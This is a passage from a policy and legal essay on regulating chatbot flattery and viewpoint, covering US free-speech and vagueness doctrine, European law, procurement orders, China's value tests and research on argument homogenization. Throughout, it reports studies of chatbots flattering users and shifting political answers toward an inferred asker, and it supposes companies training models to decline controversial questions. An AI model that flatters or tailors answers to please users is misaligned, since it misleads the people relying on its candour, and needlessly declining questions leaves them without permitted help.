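Supporters of regulation can reply that flattery is a product defect, like a faulty brake, so the First Amendment doesn't protect it. On this view, developers tune a chatbot's personality with reward signals, and flattery is a side effect of bad tuning. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold companies accountable for the harm their products do. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* gives this argument some support, because it treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

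That distinction works for features you can describe without mentioning what the chatbot says, such as age checks and memory that is off by default. A legislature might also forbid developers to use daily return rates as a training reward. Companies would object that training is an editorial choice, as Bartholdi argues, but the rule would govern how they build the model rather than which words it produces. It would have perhaps an even chance of surviving a court challenge.

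Flattery, by contrast, is speech. A lawyer can't show that a chatbot flattered someone without quoting its words, and the alleged injury comes from a person believing them. Calling the words a defect doesn't stop them from being speech, just as a bad novel is still speech if someone calls it defective.

Private lawsuits raise the same problem, because a court order to pay damages is also an act of the state. According to the Free Speech Center's article on liability, developers facing broad liability are likely to restrict what their models can say. But a family's claim that a chatbot encouraged suicide is much stronger than a claim over excessive praise, partly because the harm is grave and no operator will defend the encouragement as its own opinion.

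### Is "flattery" too vague?

A law can also be unconstitutional because people can't tell what it prohibits. Due process requires a law to give fair warning and to be precise enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement, and courts apply these requirements more strictly when the law restricts speech. A company that doesn't know exactly what is prohibited will avoid some lawful speech as well.

EPIC, which supports chatbot regulation, told Maryland's legislators that their bill had this fault. One version referred to outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses", and EPIC pointed out that a forecast of sunshine will please many people and disappoint those hoping for snow. EPIC also objected to defining a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's "social needs", because people's needs differ. California's law uses nearly the same phrase to define which chatbots it covers, so opponents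 could challenge that definition as well as the flattery clause.

New York's flattery ban is even more open to a vagueness challenge, because the law doesn't define the word and experts often disagree about whether a particular reply is flattery. The state's best answer is that "flattery" is an ordinary English word with clear examples, such as telling a child that careless homework deserves a Nobel Prize. The Supreme Court has held that someone whose conduct is clearly covered by a law can't complain that it is vague for others. This would help New York against a company that had already clearly broken the rule, but less against one that sued beforehand, arguing that the whole clause deters lawful speech.

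Regulations could remove much of the vagueness, but even a perfectly clear ban on flattery would face the other objection, that it restricts speech based on its content.

### The difference that protecting minors makes

States have a compelling interest in protecting children, but not every law meant to protect them is valid. In 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The studies California cited showed correlation rather than causation, and the effects they found were small and hard to distinguish from those of cartoons.

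A judge who followed *Brown* would ask New York for evidence that flattery harms teenagers. The main experiments on flattery would give the state limited support, because they studied adults and found mostly small effects.

Recent rulings on children's use of social media conflict. A federal judge in Virginia blocked daily time limits for minors in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). California's chatbot law could face a similar ruling because it sets default time limits for children. In Nebraska, a judge blocked age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor accounts (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)).

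States have also won cases. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeal court, upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Masnick (2026) criticizes on the blog Techdirt as a product of moral panic. The Supreme Court then let Texas enforce a law on parental consent for app downloads, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. Laws that control access may now be easier to defend, but none of these cases let a state decide what tone a service takes with the children it admits.

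The effect on adults complicates New York's defence, because an operator that doesn't check ages must give them the restricted chatbot too. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors had no right to the material and that the burden on adults was incidental. A chatbot's opinion about an essay isn't obscene for anyone, so an adult who must prove their age to hear it has a much stronger case than the pornography sites had.

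### How five rules would fare

The table gives rough chances that each rule would survive a free speech or vagueness challenge in the United States. These estimates are judgments rather than calculations, and they assume that courts treat ordinary chatbot replies as protected speech.

| Rule | Covering all users | Covering only minors | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | 90% | 95% | Whether the notice stays brief |
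| Label with test results | 60% | 65% | Whether the results are facts or opinions |
| Voluntary certification | 95% | 95% | Whether companies can really decline |
| Ban on flattery | 10% | 25% | Evidence of harm, and vagueness |
| Persona mandate | 3% | 10% | Whether a narrower rule would do |

If courts decided that chatbot replies were not speech, only the vagueness objection would remain, and a flattery ban covering all users might have a 70% chance of surviving a legal challenge. If courts protected the replies as speech, its chance would be 10%. With an 80% probability of that protection, the ban's overall chance is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70%, or 22%.

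A notice that says "You are talking to an AI" is true, brief and about the product, and it prevents a kind of deception. In a 1988 case, the Supreme Court said that a state could require paid charity fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, even though charity fundraising is fully protected speech. FIRE, a free speech group, objects to New York's existing and proposed chatbot rules, including a similar reminder, and compares them with social media laws that courts have blocked. Its objection is weak against a single notice but stronger against hourly pop-ups that an adult must dismiss.

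A company required to label its chatbot with a sycophancy score would argue that the score is the state's opinion expressed as a number, since someone had to choose the test questions and decide what counts as a flaw. This argument is good against a letter grade but poor against a count of abandoned answers. Attaching the message to a product wouldn't by itself make the requirement constitutional. Hogan Lovells' *Court temporarily blocks enforcement of Texas SB 25's warning label requirement* describes a ruling that temporarily blocked warnings on foods containing certain ingredients. The warnings would have told shoppers that foreign authorities advise against those ingredients.

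A government can avoid the argument by testing the chatbots itself and publishing the scores on its own website, so that nobody has to carry a message they disagree with. Martínez recommended this sort of alternative to Colorado. For chatbots, it would work nearly as well as a label, because a label would mainly influence developers.

**Voluntary certification.** A state may praise the chatbots it likes, and a company that doesn't apply for certification loses no freedom. But certification would not really be voluntary if a company needed it to avoid prosecution, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Reserving the name "candid mode" for chatbots that pass a test should also be lawful if the name would otherwise mislead people. But a state can't redefine ordinary words however it likes. In 2017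 a federal appeals court ruled against Florida, which had forbidden a dairy to call its skim milk "skim milk" unless it added vitamin A.

Defenders of the flattery ban can say that companies disown flattery, that users don't knowingly ask for it, and that the ban doesn't restrict any honest opinion. But a judge could name several less restrictive alternatives, such as labels, settings and public test results. A duty to take reasonable measures would be somewhat more likely to be upheld than New York's version, with a chance of perhaps 20% if it covered all users and 40% if it covered only minors, because it punishes fewer honest mistakes and so deters less lawful speech. A ban limited to chatbots' false claims to be human would be much more likely to be upheld than either.

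A persona mandate requiring chatbots to sound neutral would control how people hear ideas, and the Supreme Court recognized in 1971 that the First Amendment protects the emotional force of words as well as their literal content. Supporters could point out that adults may change the default, but in 1965 the Court held that the government could not require people to return a card to the Post Office to receive certain mail. The state could also argue that young children misunderstand what they are talking to. The notice addresses most of that concern without requiring a neutral tone.

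### The European test

European judges would assess the same rules differently, under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A government may restrict this freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues an aim the article lists, such as protecting health or the rights of others, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires proportionality, so judges weigh how much a rule restricts expression against how much it achieves.

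The European Court of Human Rights gives governments little latitude over political debate and considerably more over commercial expression, without first sorting rules by whether they depend on content. In 1989 it upheld, by the narrowest margin, a German order that stopped a trade publication from repeating criticisms of a mail-order company, even though some of the criticisms were true.

A law must also be clear enough for people to foresee its consequences, with legal advice if necessary. This standard is easier to meet than American vagueness doctrine. New York's flattery clause might meet it if regulations explained the clause, but heavy fines for isolated compliments would still look disproportionate.

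Disclosure rules have strong legal support in Europe. The EU already requires chatbot providers to tell adults as well as minors that they are talking to an AI. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld health warnings that cover 65% of the front and back of a cigarette packet, so it is unlikely to strike down a requirement to show a screen of accurate test results.

A duty to test for sycophancy and reduce it would probably survive a free-speech challenge too, if it allowed for honest mistakes and left tone to the developer. Whether a rule is proportionate still depends on the evidence, and the small effects measured so far would support a modest duty better than a ban. A compulsory neutral manner for adults would be the hardest rule to defend, because a company could show the court a warm chatbot that passes every test of candour.

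## Would a standard protect or reduce diversity of viewpoint?

People who worry about how chatbots affect public debate have two fears, which are reasons for opposite policies. One is that a few companies already give hundreds of millions of people much the same outlook. The other is that a state standard would give everyone the outlook of the government of the day. There is some evidence for both. Chatbots narrow the range of arguments in what people write. Within a year of setting conditions on the outlook of the models it buys, the US government proposed to police the outlook of models that everyone uses.

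### Do chatbots make people's arguments more alike?

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared people and chatbots on the same questions. They took 195 debates from the *New York Times*, to which invited writers had contributed 1,039 short essays, and had five leading models from different companies write essays on them too. An essay's main argument counted as unique if no other essay in a small sample from the same debate made substantially the same one. For a group of n essays, d of which share a given essay's argument, and samples of m essays, the chance that the argument is unique is:

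C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If you and eight others write, and one of them shares your argument, a sample of five that includes you will leave that person out half the time, so your argument scores 0.5.

On average, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended maintaining basic hygiene without neurotically pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument. Others wrote about religious purification, or about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

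The gap probably overstates how much more varied ordinary people are than chatbots. Newspaper editors tend to invite people who disagree, and Kim and colleagues reduced each model's answers to one representative argument, which hides any variety among them. But even when the researchers told the models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model covered only 50 to 55% of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

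A standard's effect on diversity of viewpoint depends partly on whether people who write with a chatbot still express their own views. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among heavy users. But only 27 people used the chatbot heavily, and they chose to, so some may have relied on it because they had no strong opinion to begin with.

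Their second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three models. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and they pushed the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, a model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

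Chatbots can also change what people think. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who wrote with a biased model later gave survey answers closer to its bias. *DeliberationBench* (2026) is more reassuring. Of the Americans in its experiment who discussed political issues with a model, 44% reported that it had changed their views. Their average shifts resembled those in deliberative polls, where citizens study balanced material and discuss it before answering. So some of the convergence may come from learning, which is hardly harmful. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, where people used a chatbot for their own purposes, opinion moved by only about 1 percentage point.

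### Which way the models lean

Most leading models lean moderately to the left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, though not by a statistically significant amount.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) looked at which arguments models mention, put first and develop at length in open-ended answers. All eight models it tested fell on the libertarian left (socially liberal and economically left-wing). Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, opened with a libertarian or left-wing argument about 60% of the time.

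Chatbots' political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default, with answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63% of 1,540 survey questions. Their answers moved right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left moved the most, which the paper interprets as models adapting to their audience rather than expressing a fixed ideology. That correlation is weak support for the interpretation, because it comes from only six models and the ones furthest left had the most room to move right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also warns against treating a left-libertarian score as proof of a stable ideology, because some models' answers contain little political signal.

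Someone who reveals nothing about their politics will probably get slightly left-leaning answers, and someone who sounds conservative will get answers that lean left less. The first fear therefore has a factual basis, at least for writing. The evidence that this slant changes many people's politics in everyday use is much weaker.

### The US government as a buyer

President Donald Trump signed an order on AI purchasing on July 23, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

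- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

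The first principle would suit almost any government. The second targets progressive ideas, since the order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), under which it lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The ban on encoding judgments covers only what a developer does intentionally, so a left-wing lean that came from training text or raters' tastes wouldn't obviously breach it. A supplier can also satisfy the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. Read literally, this might let a company sell the government an openly partisan chatbot, although the demand for a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool suggests otherwise.

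In December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way for users to report biased outputs. They can ask for more if the use calls for it, including system prompts and the results of bias tests that pair opposing political questions. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to change their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. That criticism is fair if the aim is to verify neutrality, but weak checks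 also give officials less power to impose their own views.

Agencies have since moved in different directions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause in June 2026 that included the neutrality principle, and received more than 75 comments. A trade coalition objected that contractors who don't control a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software company Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the clause.

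The GSA's new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and objectively, so their duty concerns efforts rather than results. However, the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Those tests could count against a model even if its developer didn't intend the lean, so in that respect the clause reaches further than the order did.

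The Pentagon has kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that an October 20 memo calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language that each branch can adapt.

### State laws and "truthful outputs"

The July 2025 order said that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace. Less than five months later, a second order intervened in that marketplace by targeting state laws. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells the Commerce Department to list state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs", along with laws that may force companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. A Justice Department task force would challenge state laws in court, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband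 funding. The order cites as an example a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to produce false results.

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to explain when that law overrides the states. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on its answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Consumers expect a chatbot to be accurate and objective.
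2. A company that quietly steers its chatbot toward an ideological goal deceives them.
3. It deceives them even if a state law required the steering.
4. A state can't make a company break federal law, so the state law gives way.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says companies may avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing that the model puts other aims ahead of those consumers would expect.

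Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that no unaltered model exists to serve as a baseline, because post-training always involves choices about which replies are better. They add that a future commission could use the same power to declare that a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety suppress accuracy. They accept that the government may choose the models it buys for itself.

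Their argument about the baseline is convincing for a model's outlook as a whole but not for single facts. A regulator can check whether a railway opened in 1863 and count how often a chatbot abandons the correct answer under pressure. No such count can establish how a chatbot should describe affirmative action. The FTC's draft illustrates the danger by citing "so-called 'equity'" as an objective that might suppress accuracy, which puts the agency on one side of a political argument.

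The order could affect state laws on chatbot personality. A ban on flattery should be fairly safe, since it isn't truthful to call careless homework brilliant. New York's memory rule is more vulnerable because it could stop a chatbot from giving a child a true warning about peanuts. The order exempts child safety laws from the federal legislation it asks officials to draft, but not from lawsuits or the FTC's reasoning, and it doesn't exempt laws that protect adults. The Commerce Department might even add a compulsory sycophancy score to its list as a forced disclosure.

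### China's official values

China regulates chatbots' viewpoints directly. Its general rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The rules also forbid content that incites subversion of state power. They are separate from the 2026 Measures on human-like services, and they cover general-purpose chatbots and users of every age.

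A 2024 technical standard tests chatbots for these values. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse at most 5% of another sample, on subjects such as history and the political system, because officials want it to give approved answers to those questions.

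An American company that dislikes the purchasing order can give up federal contracts and sell to everyone else, while a company that fails China's test can't offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. The Chinese test, with its question bank, random sample and 90% pass mark, is uncomfortably similar in form to a certificate of candour. A government with a system for checking whether chatbots criticize bad business plans could check their politics just by changing the questions. A legislature that creates such a system should therefore write the permitted subjects into the statute, so that officials can revise the questions but can't add any about political opinions.

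### Can a rule govern manner and leave opinions alone?

It can in some cases, and the wording makes most of the difference.

#### A ban on flattery about politics

Suppose a user writes that rent control always backfires and that hardly anyone understands why. A chatbot could praise the user by replying "You see this more clearly than most economists", or endorse the opinion by replying "You're right". An official can forbid the praise without having any view on rent control, and can apply the same rule to a user who thinks rent control works. But the official would have to decide whether the user is right before forbidding the endorsement. Evidence can help the official decide whether rent control always backfires, but deciding whether it is fair would mean ruling on a political question.

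Paired tests can check whether a chatbot applies the rule evenly to opposing views. If it praises 30% of users who oppose rent control and 10% of those who support it, the gap is a fault regardless of which side is right.

Even a carefully drafted rule could change the political content of answers, though. Suppose a model's answers score −1.1 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right) when it has no information about the user, and −0.6 when the user sounds conservative. If the developer trains the model not to adjust to users' apparent views at all, conservative users will also get answers that score −1.1, which are further from their own views, even if the rule never mentions politics. A regulator that tests for political sycophancy should publish the model's default lean next to the result, because otherwise a developer could score well with a consistently partisan model.

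Requiring chatbots to argue against users' views would be worse than banning praise. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people trusted an opposing chatbot less than other chatbots but shifted their opinions more after talking to it. Requiring chatbots to challenge political beliefs could therefore increase the influence of the model's own outlook.

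#### New York's bar on personal opinions

New York's ban on chatbots sharing personal opinions with minors seems neutral because it treats every opinion alike. It also stops one company from telling millions of teenagers what it thinks about abortion.

But a chatbot can often comply just by rewording a claim. If a 16-year-old asks about the death penalty, it is illegal for the chatbot to reply "I think it's wrong," though it may be legal to reply "The death penalty is wrong," which doesn't show the student that this is only an opinion. The best reply under the law would attribute the arguments to supporters and opponents, but the clause doesn't require that.

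Enforcement could also be selective. The attorney general of New York is an elected politician and will have to choose which of many chatbot replies to act on. An attorney general who pursued only chatbots that criticized the police would be using a neutral clause for partisan ends. The risk extends to adults who haven't passed an age check.

#### A duty of balance

If a law required a chatbot to give a balanced answer about whether doctors should be allowed to help patients die, someone would have to decide that the question is contested, how many sides it has and how much space each deserves. These decisions concern what the chatbot says rather than its manner. If the law also covered questions with a factual answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism, a balanced answer would mislead people.

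From 1949 to 1987, the United States had a similar rule for broadcasters. The Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views. In the 1960s, Democratic operatives used it to pressure right-wing radio stations. The regulator abandoned the doctrine after concluding that it led stations to avoid controversy. A chatbot company could avoid controversy more easily than a radio station, by training its model to decline controversial questions.

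Requiring balance between two sides wouldn't do much for variety either. When Kim and colleagues asked models for diverse essays, the share of essays supporting each debate's proposition fell to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure. That would have satisfied a rule that counted sides, but the models still missed about half the human arguments.

Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, adds two practical objections. The user and the chatbot create a conversation together, so it is hard to hold the chatbot alone responsible for how varied the conversation is. Checking real conversations for balance would also mean reading some very private ones. Of the cases here, only a duty of balance would require a regulator to take positions on opinions in order to enforce it.

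### Designs that keep more than one outlook

Diversity can mean that people differ from one another or that each person hears a range of views, and a measure that helps one can hurt the other. If every user had a chatbot that shared their politics, the population would stay diverse but each person would hear only agreement, which Joshi calls a "filter bubble of one". If everyone used the same balanced chatbot, each person would hear several views, but they might all write similar, cautious essays. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically for language. In the model, shared assistance can make each writer easier to understand but reduce variety across the population, while personalized assistance can preserve that variety under some conditions.

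The least burdensome design is a minimum standard that bans a few traits, such as unwarranted praise and false claims to be human. It wouldn't reduce diversity of viewpoint, but it wouldn't increase it either. Companies would have to do some testing before each update, and, as with certification, large developers could try to influence the tests. A future government could also try to add "bias" to the list of banned traits, so the list belongs in a statute.

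A regulator could instead certify several personalities, so that no single one became official, but this would cost more. If ten companies each offered four personalities and each personality needed three full tests a year, laboratories would run 120 tests instead of 30, and small developers would struggle to pay for their share. Whoever approves the list of personalities would have most of the power. If the list included a "conservative" and a "progressive" chatbot, an official would have to decide what conservatives and progressives think. Chatbots that differed only in tone, such as a warm one and a dry one, might still make the same arguments.

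Another possibility is to have users choose a personality at first use, with no option preselected. This would reach the roughly three quarters of regular users in the British survey who never change the tone settings. It would take each user a few seconds and require very little from the developer. But the company that designs the screen controls the order and descriptions of the options. When Google introduced a choice of search engines on Android phones in Europe, it first auctioned the places to rivals, then dropped the auction in 2021 after complaints. A regulator should require a random order and plain descriptions. The options should concern manner, such as how bluntly the chatbot criticizes work, because a menu of political outlooks would encourage people to shut out disagreement before asking their first question.

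Standards bodies outside government could write the rules for any of these designs, which would make it harder for a new administration to rewrite them quickly. But the process would be slow, and the largest companies would again have the most influence. Governments can also capture such a standard by refusing to buy anything that doesn't meet their preferred version of it. Accepting several competing standards, as long as each included the same short list of minimum requirements, would make capture harder for both companies and governments. It would also make scores harder to compare, so a label would be less useful.

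None of these designs does much to reduce the sameness that Kim and colleagues measured. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF see concentration in the AI industry as a reason to enforce competition law, and more independent developers would at least make it harder for one company or government to shape how all chatbots respond. But the five models already came from competing companies, so competition alone may not widen the range of arguments. Developers would probably have to train for variety, and a regulator could encourage them by publishing how many distinct arguments each chatbot offers on a set of open questions, without judging which arguments are right.
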